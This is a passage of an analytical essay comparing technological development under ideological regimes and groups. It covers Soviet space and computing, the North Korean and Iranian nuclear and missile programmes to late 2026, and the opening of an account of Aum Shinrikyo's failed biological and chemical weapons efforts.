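His dissent damaged the regime's reputation much more than its weapons development, which others continued. Few of his colleagues joined him in public, but many used their influence more quietly, sometimes with more success. According to da Silva Neto and Kojevnikov, nuclear physicists used the standing they had gained from the bomb to win back foreign contacts for Soviet science, and in 1956 they turned one of their secret laboratories into an international institute at Dubna. This also spread free discussion beyond the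 enclaves, which a ruler might have wanted to prevent, though it benefited Soviet research.

### Technologies that reach the whole economy

Building a nuclear bomb is well suited to an enclave because the state is the only customer, a test shows whether the bomb works, and most of the labour is mining and construction, which don't require free discussion.

Electric power and computing are different because much of their value comes from people outside the laboratory who find new uses for them and report problems. A government that kept such a technology inside an enclave would lose those uses and reports. If it expanded the enclave to include every firm that used the technology, it would in effect give up doctrinal control.

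A regime could also stop applying doctrine to technical questions anywhere and enforce it only in politics, as China's leaders largely did after 1978. This removes the need for an enclave as long as technical and political questions are separate, but some technologies raise both. Soviet institutions, for example, kept photocopiers in locked rooms and recorded who used them, because the machines could copy dissident writing such as Sakharov's essay as well as engineering drawings.

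## Soviet space and computing: early leads and later lag

The Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, on 4 October 1957 and put the first person into orbit, Yuri Gagarin, on 12 April 1961. But it never landed anyone on the Moon, which American astronauts reached in July 1969. In computing, Soviet engineers had a working machine about two years after the British, then fell years behind and stayed there. Both fields had military money and high priority, so they are a good test of whether a protected sector can keep up with a rival that keeps improving.

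### Korolev's rocket

The police arrested Sergei Korolev, who later designed the rocket that launched Sputnik and Gagarin, in June 1938 on a false charge of sabotage. He almost died in a Siberian gold-mining camp before joining Tupolev's prison bureau. The government freed him in 1944, sent him to Germany the next year to study the V-2, and made him chief designer of long-range missiles in 1946. It kept his name secret until he died in 1966.

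The Soviet lead in space came from a military requirement. In the early 1950s Soviet officials expected their hydrogen bombs to be very heavy, so they ordered a missile that could carry about five tonnes to another continent. The missile, the R-7, first flew successfully in August 1957 and needed little change to put a satellite into orbit. Sputnik weighed 84 kilograms, while the first American satellite, launched four months later, weighed about 14. Soviet rockets could lift more partly because Soviet warhead design was behind. American engineers had learned to make lighter warheads, so they needed less powerful missiles.

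The lead was also short. Wernher von Braun, who had directed V-2 development, worked for the American army after the war. His team could probably have launched a satellite in 1956, but the government had given the task to another programme. An American orbited the Earth ten months after Gagarin.

### The lost race to the Moon

President Kennedy committed the United States to a Moon landing in May 1961. Soviet leaders did not approve one until August 1964, and even then they divided the work between rival designers. Korolev was to land a cosmonaut on the Moon, and Vladimir Chelomei, who employed Khrushchev's son, was to send one around it.

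Korolev also quarrelled over fuels with Valentin Glushko, the country's leading designer of rocket engines, who refused to build the engines Korolev wanted. Korolev turned instead to Nikolai Kuznetsov, whose bureau made aircraft engines. Kuznetsov's rocket engines were efficient but small, so Korolev's Moon rocket, the N1, needed 30 of them in its first stage, compared with five in the American Saturn V. The designers competed through their political patrons, and nobody at the top settled their disputes in time, even though dictatorships are supposed to be good at concentrating on a single goal. NASA used many competing companies but chose one design and made them all work on it.

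The Soviet programme also had much less money than Apollo, which cost about 25 billion dollars. The Americans test-fired their whole first stage on the ground, but the Soviet managers did not build a stand for this, to save time and money. The 30 engines therefore ran together for the first time in flight. All four launches, in February and July 1969, June 1971 and November 1972, failed before the first stage had finished firing. The July 1969 explosion wrecked the launch pad 17 days before Apollo 11 landed. The government stopped the project in 1974 and did not admit until 1989 that it had tried to reach the Moon.

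Doctrine explains little of this failure, since nothing in Marxism dictated the number of engines. The Soviet Union also remained active in space, launching the first space station in 1971 and later holding the records for long flights. But Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, writes that the space programme ran on a "computing shoestring" and considers this one reason American achievements increasingly overshadowed it.

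### Lebedev's machines and the attack on cybernetics

Sergei Lebedev, an electrical engineer in Kiev, built the MESM, the first Soviet stored-program computer (one that keeps its instructions in memory along with its data). It began working in 1951, before any other computer of this kind in continental Europe. In 1953 the Soviet Union became the third country to manufacture a computer in series.

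Mikhail Lavrentyev, who directed the main computing institute in Moscow and later founded Akademgorodok, took a much gloomier view at the time. In September 1950 he told his staff that they were 10 to 15 years behind the Americans (Gerovitch 2001, *‘Mathematical Machines’ of the Cold War*). He was urging them to catch up within five years, and the MESM's date suggests that he exaggerated.

The military took almost all the computing time. In 1955 a commission recommended reserving at least 20% of the time at the Academy of Sciences' computing centre for unclassified research, but the commission's members were defence scientists, who largely ignored the recommendation. The cosmonaut Georgy Grechko recalled that the bomb designers used Lebedev's second computer, the BESM, by day, Korolev's staff used it at night, and astronomers got perhaps five minutes.

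In the same years the Soviet press attacked cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener had founded the field in 1948, and he and his followers compared the brain to a computer. Soviet critics called cybernetics a pseudo-science that served imperialism. According to Nautilus' *How the Computer Got Its Revenge on the Soviet Union*, two of the critics had not read Wiener, and his book disappeared from Soviet libraries after the first attack.

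The critics did not object to computers as calculating machines, and some praised them. Computer specialists therefore presented their work as pure engineering. They wrote "storage" instead of "memory" and cut comparisons between people and machines from translated textbooks. This protected the machines but discouraged people from using them in biology, sociology and economics. Goodman calls the belief that Stalin's government suppressed computing "something of a myth", though he adds that mathematical methods in economic planning met serious ideological opposition.

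The campaign ended soon after Stalin's death. By 1961 the party's official programme listed cybernetics among the sciences that would help build communism. Geneticists called their subject "biological cybernetics" to defend it against Lysenko's followers, according to Baltic Worlds' *The Cybernetics Scare and the Origins of the Internet* (2009).

### Copying IBM

The gap grew widest when American businesses began to use computers for payrolls, stock records and accounts. IBM built more than 14,000 machines of one series between 1960 and 1963. The Soviet Union made perhaps 3,000 of its important M-20 and M-220 models in about 15 years. According to the CIA's *Production of Computers in the USSR* (1971), Soviet factories produced about 800 computers in 1970 and American factories about 16,000. Soviet workers did so much of the assembly by hand that two computers of the same model sometimes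 could not run the same program.

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could all run the same programs. A Soviet family, the Ural-10 series, went into production at about the same time, but it was hard to program and badly suited to office work. Factories probably made no more than 1,000 of them. In 1967 Soviet officials announced another family, Ryad. The CIA reported that the final decision to follow IBM's design apparently came in 1969, when East European allies joined the project.

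The main attraction of IBM compatibility was software, since IBM and its customers had spent several billion dollars writing programs that a compatible machine could run. The Soviet project was also short of experienced staff. A participant recalls in the Russian Virtual Computer Museum's *An Essay on forming the Unified System of Electronic Computers (Part II)* that it had to recruit many programmers straight from university, and that this decided the choice in favour of IBM's software.

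By Soviet standards the decision was a success. Ryad gave ordinary Soviet users their first general access to disk storage and to printers that could print Russian text. But the machines were already old by American standards. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) compares when equivalent civilian products reached customers, and Goodman gives dates for earlier machines.

| Technology | Soviet lag | Source |
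|---|---|---|
| First stored-program computer (1951) | 2 years | Goodman |
| M-220, a transistor computer (1964) | 6 years behind the first large commercial one | Goodman |
| First Ryad family (early 1970s) | 7–8 years | CIA |
| Second Ryad family (late 1970s) | 7–8 years | CIA |
| Microprocessors (1984) | 4–6 years | CIA |
| Magnetic disks (1984) | About 10 years | CIA |
| Supercomputers (1985) | At least 9 years | CIA |

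CIA assessments of Soviet computing were not always reliable. In the 1960s, CIA analysts mistook the hopes of Soviet cyberneticians for government policy and warned of a computerised economy that might overwhelm the West. The 1971 and 1985 reports are more reliable because they are based mainly on known machines and production figures. If anything, the lags in the table are too short, since they don't account for differences in quality and quantity. The agency thought these differences put ordinary users of Ryad about four years further behind.

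Soviet engineers also copied American microprocessors, the chips that do a computer's main work, typically four to seven years after the originals appeared. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the CIA suspected that Soviet output was 100 to 1,000 times smaller. Low output slowed improvement, because engineers at a factory that makes millions of chips soon learn which production steps ruin them.

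### Why the delay persisted

A cautious copier waits to see which foreign design succeeds and then needs time to reproduce it. IBM was producing the System/360 by 1965. The Soviet bloc chose to copy that design around 1969 and had the first copies in production three or four years later. By then IBM was selling its successor, the System/370, and the copiers had to start again. Even if they worked as fast as IBM, the delay would stay the same. They could shorten the delay only by working faster than IBM or by choosing a design before the market had tested it, and they had decided to copy to avoid that risk.

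A constant delay matters more when the technology improves faster. If the best machines double in performance every two years, a country seven years behind has machines about one-eleventh as powerful, since 2^3.5 is about 11. If performance doubles only every ten years, the same delay leaves it with about 62% of the best performance. The gap in the late 1970s was close to the first case. Time's *Soviet Union* reported that the latest Soviet computers were ten to twenty times slower than current American ones. Delay mattered less for the atomic bomb, because the Soviet copy of 1949 could still destroy a city despite coming four years late.

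Buying a foreign factory did not solve the problem either. In December 1976 a Japanese firm handed over a plant in Yerevan for making plated-wire memory, a type of computer memory that the firm stopped producing that year. The plant could make 120 million bits a year, but it made fewer than 8 million in its first 18 months, less than 5% of its capacity for that period. According to the CIA report, the cause was the poor quality of Soviet metals.

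Copying does not always keep a country behind. Japanese companies also built computers to IBM's design, and Goodman calls them the most successful users of this policy. They hoped to win customers from IBM, so they had a reason to improve on what they copied. Soviet factories lacked this incentive because planners assigned them their customers.

### Glushkov's network

Soviet cyberneticians proposed linking computing centres across the country into one network to help planners run the economy, a more original idea than copying IBM. Viktor Glushkov, a computer scientist from Kiev, took the plan to the Politburo, the party's highest body, on 1 October 1970. The United States had launched ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, a year earlier, according to CIRSD's *The Soviet InterNyet*.

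The Soviet network was never built. Officials at every level saw that it could take decisions away from them, and they delayed it with repeated reviews. The Ministry of Defence was building its own network but refused to share it, because it already got all the money it asked for and feared losing some of that money. The Moscow institute in charge of the economic research did not get its first computer until 1967 and had to install it in a local school.

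According to the MIT Press Bookstore's summary of Benjamin Peters's history of the project, it failed because of unregulated competition among self-interested institutions, and in this case "the socialists behaved like capitalists". The American network also had a much easier task, which was only to let research groups share computers. Even a finished Soviet network might have done little for the economy. The American economist Kenneth Arrow, who studied the Soviet plans on behalf of the White House in the early 1960s, said that nobody had worked out how to use the huge amount of data the planners already collected.

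### Weighing the causes

Hostility to cybernetics cannot explain most of the lag, because the gap widened in the 1960s, when the party was praising it. The opposition to mathematical economics probably did more lasting harm, since it discouraged a civilian use for computers while American companies were finding uses for them in business. Doctrine also had a large indirect effect, because the party's rejection of private business was the reason for central planning.

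Central planning explains more of the lag than any other cause. Soviet computers were best where a few experts used them for calculation and worst where ordinary users needed reliable printers, repairs and training. One would expect this when a factory's main target is the number of processors it makes and unhappy customers cannot go elsewhere. Goodman reports that repairs could take a year. An institute in Uzbekistan used its Ryad computer for three hours a day instead of the expected fifteen, in a room without air conditioning where it overheated.

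Central planning also weakened civilian demand for computers. Soviet managers often relied on unofficial deals and hidden funds to meet their targets, and accurate computer records would have helped auditors discover these dealings.

Secrecy also hurt Soviet computing. In 1949 censors refused to let Fedor Maiorov publish a textbook on electronic computers, although everything in it came from published sources. In 1955 an engineer at the Academy's computing institute complained that he and his colleagues knew more about foreign research than about a rival Soviet project. Gerovitch suspects that the ministry behind that project used secrecy against the Academy.

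Western export controls did harm by keeping modern chip-making equipment out of Soviet factories, but they were not the main cause of the lag. Soviet institutions made poor use of the foreign technology they could get, and the government's own travel restrictions kept specialists from learning more. East Germany and Hungary had smaller computer industries and similar official doctrines, but they were more advanced than the Soviet Union in some respects, probably because they had more contact with the West.

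Some of the gap also reflects American strength. Britain was a strong second in computing in the early 1950s, but British and other West European firms later struggled to compete with American firms even at home. Businesses and scientists in these countries could still buy American machines, so a weak domestic industry did them much less harm.

A pragmatic authoritarian government can avoid most of these handicaps. It can leave scientific theories alone, let companies compete for customers, buy foreign machines and send students abroad. It has less influence over export controls, which, like today's controls on advanced chips, depend on whether rivals consider it a threat. It may also be unwilling to give up control of information. Soviet officials feared that computers could help opponents of the regime, and a dictator with no creed would have the same worry. Goodman thought the Communist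 Party faced a further problem because good computer services would have required a Western-style service industry, free to deal with thousands of installations across every ministry, and other industries might then have demanded the same freedom. A government that already allows private business has much less to fear from such a demand.

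## North Korea and Iran: acquiring old technology in isolation

North Korea exploded its first atomic bomb in October 2006, 61 years after the United States. Iran put its first satellite into orbit in February 2009, 51 years after Sputnik. Both governments worked under heavy sanctions, and Althaus and Harris classify both as fanatical. Neither came near the frontier in these technologies, though even an outdated bomb can deter an invasion.

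### North Korea's reactor and bombs

North Korea's first nuclear scientists trained in the Soviet Union. The country was a founding member of the international institute at Dubna in 1956 and sent researchers there for decades. The Soviet Union also supplied a small research reactor, which began running at Yongbyon, north of Pyongyang, in 1965. Around 1980 the North Koreans began building a larger reactor themselves, of a type Britain had used in the 1950s. It started up in 1986 and produced plutonium.

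Diplomacy interrupted the work in 1994, when North Korea agreed to shut the reactor in return for fuel oil and two modern power stations. The deal collapsed in late 2002, after American officials accused North Korea of secretly trying to enrich uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. After its sixth test, in September 2017, it said it had detonated a hydrogen bomb.

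The nuclear project lasted through three generations of the Kim family and a famine in the 1990s that killed perhaps 600,000 to 1 million people. It was not very expensive. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons put North Korea's nuclear spending at around 600 million dollars a year in 2021 and 2022. That is about 2% of an economy of some 30 billion dollars, though both dollar figures are rough. North Korea probably spends a quarter of its output on its armed forces, most of it on things other than nuclear weapons.

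### The Khan network

Both countries acquired the technology for the other route to a bomb, enriched uranium, through Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist. In the early 1970s Khan worked in Amsterdam for a subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that enriches uranium in centrifuges. He returned to Pakistan in 1975 with Urenco's designs and knowledge of its suppliers, which Pakistan used to build its own enrichment plant. Later he and a group of foreign middlemen sold the technology.

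Iran bought centrifuge drawings and parts from the network in 1987, reportedly for about 3 million dollars, and more in the 1990s. North Korea received nearly two dozen centrifuges, according to the memoirs of Pakistan's former president Pervez Musharraf. Pakistan had bought North Korean missiles in the 1990s, and many analysts suspect it traded centrifuges for them, but Pakistani officials say the country paid cash. In November 2010 North Korea showed Siegfried Hecker, a former director of Los Alamos, a hall that it said held 2,000 working centrifuges.

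Libya was the network's third known customer, and it got almost nothing for its money. It had more cash than North Korea and bought a more complete package, but few of its engineers could assemble the parts. It gave up the project in December 2003, two months after Western governments intercepted a shipment of centrifuge components. In *Unclear Physics* (2016), the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer argues that the project failed because Muammar Gaddafi had dismantled ordinary state institutions, which left him unable to plan or supervise a complicated project. Iran and North Korea had trained engineers and kept paying them, so they could use what Khan sold.

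### Missiles

North Korea obtained a few Soviet-made Scud missiles from Egypt around 1980 and was test-firing its own version by 1984. Iran, which Iraq was bombarding with missiles, reportedly helped pay for production and bought about 100 of the North Korean missiles in 1987 and 1988. North Korea followed with the larger Nodong in 1993. Iran's Shahab-3 and Pakistan's Ghauri, both first tested in 1998, derive from the Nodong.

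The usual account is that North Korean engineers took the Scuds apart and learned to copy and enlarge them. Markus Schiller, a German rocket engineer, disputed this in a 2012 study for the RAND Corporation. He pointed out that North Korea had tested its early missiles far less often than any other country that developed its own, and he thought many of them were Soviet hardware or depended on Soviet and Russian help. In 1992 the Russian authorities stopped about 60 Russian specialists at a Moscow airport on their way to Pyongyang. The two accounts could apply to different periods, since North Korea has tested much more often, with many visible failures, since Kim Jong Un took power in 2011. In April 2012 even state media admitted that a satellite launch had failed.

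### Buying and stealing under sanctions

The United Nations first imposed sanctions on North Korea's weapons programmes in 2006 and banned most of its main exports in 2016 and 2017. North Korean trading companies kept buying through China. John Park and Jim Walsh argued in *Stopping North Korea, Inc.* (2016) that sanctions had in some ways improved this procurement system. As the risks rose, North Korea paid higher commissions, which attracted more capable Chinese middlemen.

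The monitoring group Conflict Armament Research found about 290 foreign electronic components, most of them from companies based in the United States, in a North Korean missile that Russia had fired at the Ukrainian city of Kharkiv in January 2024. Markings on the parts showed that North Korea could not have assembled the missile before March 2023, so it had bought the parts, built the missile and shipped it within about ten months. Sanctions evidently make ordinary commercial electronics more expensive but don't keep them out. Iran buys in much the same way, through front companies in countries such as China, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates.

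North Korea also steals money by hacking. Its hackers took 81 million dollars from Bangladesh's central bank in 2016, and the FBI blamed them for stealing about 1.5 billion dollars in cryptocurrency from the exchange Bybit in February 2025. The Bybit theft was worth several times North Korea's recorded yearly exports of goods, although thieves lose some of what they steal when they launder it. In 2024 a UN panel of experts was investigating 58 suspected thefts since 2017, worth about 3 billion dollars, which it linked to the country's weapons programmes.

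North Korea's hackers also steal designs. They have broken into South Korea's atomic research institute and several of its shipbuilders, and Reuters reported in 2023 that they had spent months inside the network of NPO Mashinostroyeniya, a leading Russian missile designer. Nobody outside North Korea knows how much its engineers gained from these break-ins.

### North Korea's arsenal in late 2026

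*World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), in the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that North Korea had assembled about 60 warheads by January 2026 and had material for at least 90. CNA's *South Korea estimates North Korea has up to 120 nuclear warheads* (2026) reports that South Korea's defence minister gave a range of 80 to 120 in August, a day after President Trump said 57. These figures are unavoidably uncertain because inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) have not entered the country since 2009 and rely on satellite pictures and open sources.

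North Korea's arsenal is growing. In late October the country finished the outside of another extension to the Yongbyon enrichment plant, and it probably enriches uranium at two other sites, Kangson and Kusong (AFP, *N. Korea external works on enrichment facility extension complete*, 2026). Panda calls Kim's November inspection of the country's warheads the most significant since 2023 (*What Kim Jong Un's latest nuclear tour signals about his stance*, 2026). Earlier that month state media announced a test of cruise missiles with cluster warheads, days after a similar test with short-range ballistic missiles (Zwirko, *North Korea claims first test of smaller cluster warheads on cruise missiles*, 2026).

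Russia has ended much of North Korea's isolation. North Korea began sending it shells and missiles in 2023 and more than 10,000 soldiers in late 2024, and SIPRI (2026) lists the fighting between Ukraine and the two countries among the interstate wars of 2025. In return, Russia supplied oil and air-defence equipment. It also vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the sanctions. The war gives North Korea data on how its missiles perform in combat, which it could not buy. *North Korea's diversifying missile arsenal complicates South's defense* (Yi, 2026) quotes experts who think such data may have made the missiles more accurate, though North Korea's own claims remain unverified.

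### Iran's universities and its nuclear programme

Iran's nuclear programme began under the Shah, with American help. The United States supplied a research reactor that started up in Tehran in 1967, and in the 1970s the Massachusetts Institute of Technology trained a group of Iranian nuclear engineers. Ali Akbar Salehi, who earned his doctorate there in 1977, later ran the Islamic Republic's atomic energy organisation.

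The 1979 revolution set back Iran's nuclear programme. The new government dropped the Shah's plans for a chain of power reactors, which it regarded as an expensive dependence on the West, and many specialists left. In 1980 it closed the universities for more than two years to make them Islamic and dismissed teachers it considered unsuitable. It has barred Bahá'ís from higher education ever since. These measures were the clearest harm that doctrine did to Iranian science. But the universities reopened, and the state did not try to replace physics or engineering with an Islamic version. It revived the nuclear programme during the war with Iraq.

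Later governments greatly expanded the universities, and Iran now ranks among the 20 countries that publish the most scientific papers, but many of its best graduates leave. Maryam Mirzakhani, the first woman to win a Fields Medal, studied at Sharif University of Technology in Tehran and made her career in the United States. *Migration and Brain Drain from Iran* (2020), by Pooya Azadi and colleagues at Stanford, estimates that the number of Iranian-born people living abroad rose from about half a million before the revolution to 3.1 million in 2019. Some left to escape religious rules or political repression, and others because sanctions and mismanagement had ruined their prospects. Iran still trains enough engineers to staff a few favoured programmes, but emigration has left its civilian industry badly short of skilled people.

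Foreign governments have tried to remove the specialists who stayed. Assassins killed four scientists between 2010 and 2012 and Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's weapons research, in 2020. Iranian officials blamed Israel. In June 2025 Israel killed at least 14 more, by its own count. Iran had enriched uranium to higher levels after each earlier round of killings, which suggests that it could replace the knowledge it lost. The 2025 killings may have a slower effect, since several of the dead were senior university teachers. In Germany the dismissal of leading professors damaged departments for decades.

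The direct cost of Iran's nuclear programme is uncertain. In a 2013 report for the Carnegie Endowment, Ali Vaez and Karim Sadjadpour estimated that the country's single power reactor, at Bushehr, had cost nearly 11 billion dollars. They estimated that the nuclear dispute had cost Iran well over 100 billion dollars in lost foreign investment and oil income, about a sixth of its annual output at the time. North Korea had much less trade to lose.

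### The strikes and the missing uranium

Under a 2015 agreement, Iran limited its uranium enrichment in return for sanctions relief. The United States withdrew in 2018, and by 2021 Iran was enriching uranium to 60% purity, close to the roughly 90% that weapons need. On 13 June 2025 Israel began a 12-day bombing campaign, which the United States joined. According to *The status of Iran's uranium enrichment programme* (Murphy, 2026), the bombing destroyed or badly damaged the three enrichment plants known to be operating. The IAEA estimates that Iran then had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60%, enough for ten weapons if enriched further. But the agency had no credible sign of a coordinated weapons programme.

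Inspectors had returned to many of the undamaged sites by November 2025 (IAEA, 2025). A second and longer war began on 28 February 2026, and Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections* reports further attacks on nuclear facilities. An airstrike at the start of the war killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. His son Mojtaba succeeded him, but Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran's New Leaders Post-Ali Khamenei* (2026) describes a group of soldiers, clerics and civilians making the decisions. The IAEA stopped all inspections in February and resumed them in June only at Bushehr (IAEA, 2026).

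Negotiations have not settled what will happen to Iran's enriched uranium. AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war* (2026) reports terms that required Iran at least to dilute the uranium in return for a temporary waiver of sanctions. In October the American vice president was still naming conditions for ending the war. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Iran Will Not Allow Enriched Nuclear Material to Leave the Country* (2026) reports that Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said in November that not a particle of enriched material would leave the country.

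The IAEA still cannot say where the uranium is. Its director general told the agency's board that month that it had inspected only Bushehr in the previous quarter, according to *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* (Murphy, 2026). The agency is also "increasingly concerned" about a fourth enrichment plant, at Isfahan, which Iran declared the day before the first bombing. It doesn't know the plant's exact location or whether it contains nuclear material, according to *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (Reuters, 2026). Iran's ambassador replied that holding Iran responsible was blaming the victim, according to Iranian state television's *Iran rejects unlimited IAEA inspections amid continued military threats* (Press TV, 2026).

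### What doctrine did

Juche, North Korea's official doctrine of national self-reliance, favoured weapons that the country could build without an ally's permission. In 2013 the ruling party made nuclear weapons and economic growth its joint priorities. There is little sign that the doctrine interfered with the physics or engineering. In practice, North Korean engineers depended on Soviet training, Pakistani centrifuges and American electronics, and nobody seems to have stopped them on ideological grounds.

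Juche did more harm in civilian industries such as textiles, which were not protected as the weapons programme was. The regime promoted vinylon, a stiff synthetic fibre made from local coal and limestone, as a patriotic alternative to imported materials long after other countries had switched to cheaper and more comfortable fibres.

In Iran, religious doctrine may have restrained work on nuclear weapons. Ali Khamenei declared the weapons forbidden under Islam, and Iran cited his fatwa to the IAEA in 2005. Press TV's *Imam Khamenei's historic fatwa against nuclear weapons through lens of civilization-building jurisprudence* (2026) presents it as a principle drawn from the Quran. *Iran's ayatollah pushes the nuclear limits* (Isfahani, 2026) argues that it was a narrow ban on using such weapons, which officials falsely presented as a ban on the weapons themselves. The timing is consistent with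 either a religious or a pragmatic motive. The IAEA concluded in 2015 that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort until the end of 2003. Khamenei made his first known statements against the bomb around then, but a purely pragmatic government would also have had good reason to stop, because the United States had just invaded Iraq and inspectors had discovered Iran's secret enrichment work.

Such a ruling can also change. In 1988 Khomeini, the founder of the Islamic Republic, declared that the interests of the Islamic state could override even prayer and fasting. The Egyptian news site Vetogate (2026) reports that on 22 November 2026 General Mohammad Jafar Asadi, deputy head of Iran's central military headquarters, said religious rulings on building a bomb might change with circumstances, though he left the decision to the clergy. Officials have also treated a limit on missile range as flexible.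 Isfahani writes that in March 2026 Iran fired two missiles towards the base on Diego Garcia, about 4,000 kilometres away, despite a declared maximum range of 2,000 kilometres. Tehran denied the launch.

Doctrine probably harmed Iran most through foreign policy. Hostility to Israel and the United States is part of Iran's official creed and helped bring about the sanctions, the assassinations and the bombing. Iran would have faced far less of this with the same centrifuges but better relations with both countries.

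Neither creed was necessary for getting a bomb. Pakistan was also poor and under sanctions, had no comparable official doctrine, and succeeded sooner than North Korea. Successful bomb projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average and later ones about 17, although the later ones had far more published science to draw on. In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012), Jacques Hymans blames the slowdown on rulers who mismanage their scientists by bullying them and overriding their professional judgement, which a dictator can do without any creed.

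### Decades behind

The table gives the year each country reached a milestone and, in brackets, how many years it was behind the first country to do so.

| Milestone | First in the world | North Korea | Iran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile with a range of about 1,000 km | Soviet Union, 1953 | 1993 (40) | 1998 (45) |
| Satellite launched on its own rocket | Soviet Union, 1957 | 2012 (55) | 2009 (52) |
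| Intercontinental missile test | Soviet Union, 1957 | 2017 (60) | None |
| Atomic test | United States, 1945 | 2006 (61) | None |
| Hydrogen bomb test | United States, 1952 | 2017, claimed (65) | None |

These gaps exaggerate the handicap, because North Korea did not start work on its plutonium reactor until about 1980. Measured from then, its first bomb took 26 years, which is still slow, even though an agreement froze the reactor for eight of them. Although it was repeating what others had done, North Korea then needed 11 years to get from an atomic test to a claimed hydrogen bomb, compared with seven for the United States and less than three for China.

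### Thresholds and races

A threshold technology gives its owner most of the benefit once it works, however far ahead other countries are. Nuclear weapons used for deterrence are close to being a threshold technology. Suppose, using invented numbers, that each North Korean warhead has only a 5% chance of surviving an enemy attack and reaching a city. With 60 warheads, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95⁶⁰, or about 95%. With ten, it is about 40%. The real chances are not independent, since a shared fault or a good defence could stop all the missiles, but few governments would accept even a much smaller risk of losing a city.

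Nuclear weapons technology also advances slowly. Kristensen and Korda report that the replacement for America's Minuteman III missile is at least four years late and about 81% over its projected cost, so the Minuteman III, first deployed in 1970, will stay in service until at least 2050. Being 60 years behind in this field is therefore less of a disadvantage than it would be in a field that advances faster.

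When rivals keep improving their weapons, as in air combat, the value of a technology depends on what the opponent has. In June 2025 Iran was still flying American fighters that the Shah had bought in the 1970s, and Israeli aircraft bombed targets in Tehran with little opposition. Iran's weakness in the air let its enemies attack its nuclear plants before it had a nuclear weapon. North Korea was just as weak in the air, but it had artillery within range of Seoul and an alliance with China. The Clinton administration considered bombing Yongbyon in 1994 but held back, partly because it feared a war that would kill huge numbers of South Koreans.

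The threshold for deterrence can also move. If the United States became much better at finding mobile missiles or shooting them down, 60 old-fashioned warheads would deter it less. Yi describes North Korean tests of missiles launched from land and from warships, and of missiles meant to evade interception, which suggests that North Korea takes this danger seriously.

North Korea does keep up in one changing field, computer theft, where banks and exchanges constantly improve their defences. Hacking needs only a few thousand well-trained people and ordinary equipment, and the state can select mathematically gifted children early and send the best of them to work from abroad. A theft, like a bomb test, is hard to fake. Whether the hackers can continue to keep up will depend partly on their access to capable AI models, which their targets already use for defence.

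## Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State: weapons work by fanatical groups

North Korea and Iran could keep thousands of state employees on a weapons project for decades. Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese religious sect, had no state behind it. The Islamic State, the jihadist organisation that seized parts of Iraq and Syria in 2014, had only the makeshift state it set up there. The leaders of both groups were certain of their doctrine, divided humanity into the saved and the enemy, and accepted mass murder as a means. Aum spent years on biological weapons that apparently harmed nobody, and it killed more than 20 people with chemical weapons. The Islamic State mass-produced ordinary munitions to a consistent standard, but its chemical weapons killed few people.

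### Aum's money and its scientists

Shoko Asahara, a partly blind acupuncturist and yoga teacher, founded Aum in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 the sect had about 10,000 members in Japan. Followers who moved into its communes gave it their savings, and it also ran businesses, including computer shops. Estimates of its wealth go as high as $1.5 billion, though nobody has properly verified that figure. Stratfor's *The Japanese Death Cult's String of Futility* (2018) puts the cost of its unconventional weapons at tens of millions of dollars.

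The sect was good at attracting science graduates, most of whom were young and had little professional experience. Hideo Murai, who had studied astrophysics and worked for a steel company, oversaw the weapons projects. Masami Tsuchiya, an organic chemist, led the chemical work. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had a degree in veterinary medicine and had begun a doctorate on viruses.

Most of what is known about Aum's weapons work comes from *Aum Shinrikyo* (Yuki, Hough and colleagues, 2011), for which a team led by Richard Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, interviewed senior members, some of them on death row. The prisoners were recalling events from 15 or more years earlier, and the two men who made the main decisions, Murai and Asahara, contributed nothing. Murai was stabbed to death in April 1995, and Asahara never gave a coherent account before Japan executed him in July 2018.

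### How Asahara chose projects

At first, Asahara predicted an apocalypse that he and his followers could avert. Later he taught that only they would survive it, and finally that they should cause it. The last change seems to have followed the parliamentary election of 1990, in which the sect spent millions of dollars and won almost no votes.

Asahara's projects ranged from the practical to the absurd. Bleek's *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* lists plans for plasma guns and for space mirrors several miles wide. Members went to Serbia to read the inventor Nikola Tesla's papers on machines that could cause earthquakes, and the sect bought land in Australia to look for uranium. The biological programme began almost casually. Asahara asked his disciples to name the most potent poison, one of them answered, and he later ordered them to get it. Bleek, who worked on the early stages of Danzig's study,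 can find no outside event that explains why Asahara revived the programme in 1992, and attributes the decision to Asahara's whims.

### The biological failure

In 1990 Aum Shinrikyo members drove around the Tokyo area releasing what they believed was a deadly toxin. Their targets included the parliament and two American naval bases. No one fell ill, and the authorities did not notice. The group had already tested it on mice, which stayed healthy, and one member had fallen into a tank of it unharmed. In 1993 the group carried out more attacks, this time with anthrax. Neighbours complained about the smell, but these attacks also seem to have hurt no one.

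Bleek thinks the group most likely never had a dangerous organism. Even with one, he adds, it would probably have had trouble at each later step. Endo's training was in viruses, and he had little practical experience with bacteria. When the study came out, Danzig said that growing bacteria takes "a hands-on feel", whereas a trained chemist can rely much more on written instructions (CNAS, *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat*, 2011). Rosenau had already noted in *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (2001) that the effort failed despite impressive resources and dedicated staff.

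Asahara concluded that American officials had exaggerated the danger of biological weapons to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

### Matsumoto and Tokyo

The chemical programme did produce a lethal weapon. On 27 June 1994 members released the nerve agent sarin in Matsumoto, near the homes of judges who were hearing a land dispute involving the sect. The attack killed seven people, according to the Buddhist magazine Tricycle, and an eighth victim died in 2008. The police first suspected a local man who had reported the gas and whose wife was injured.

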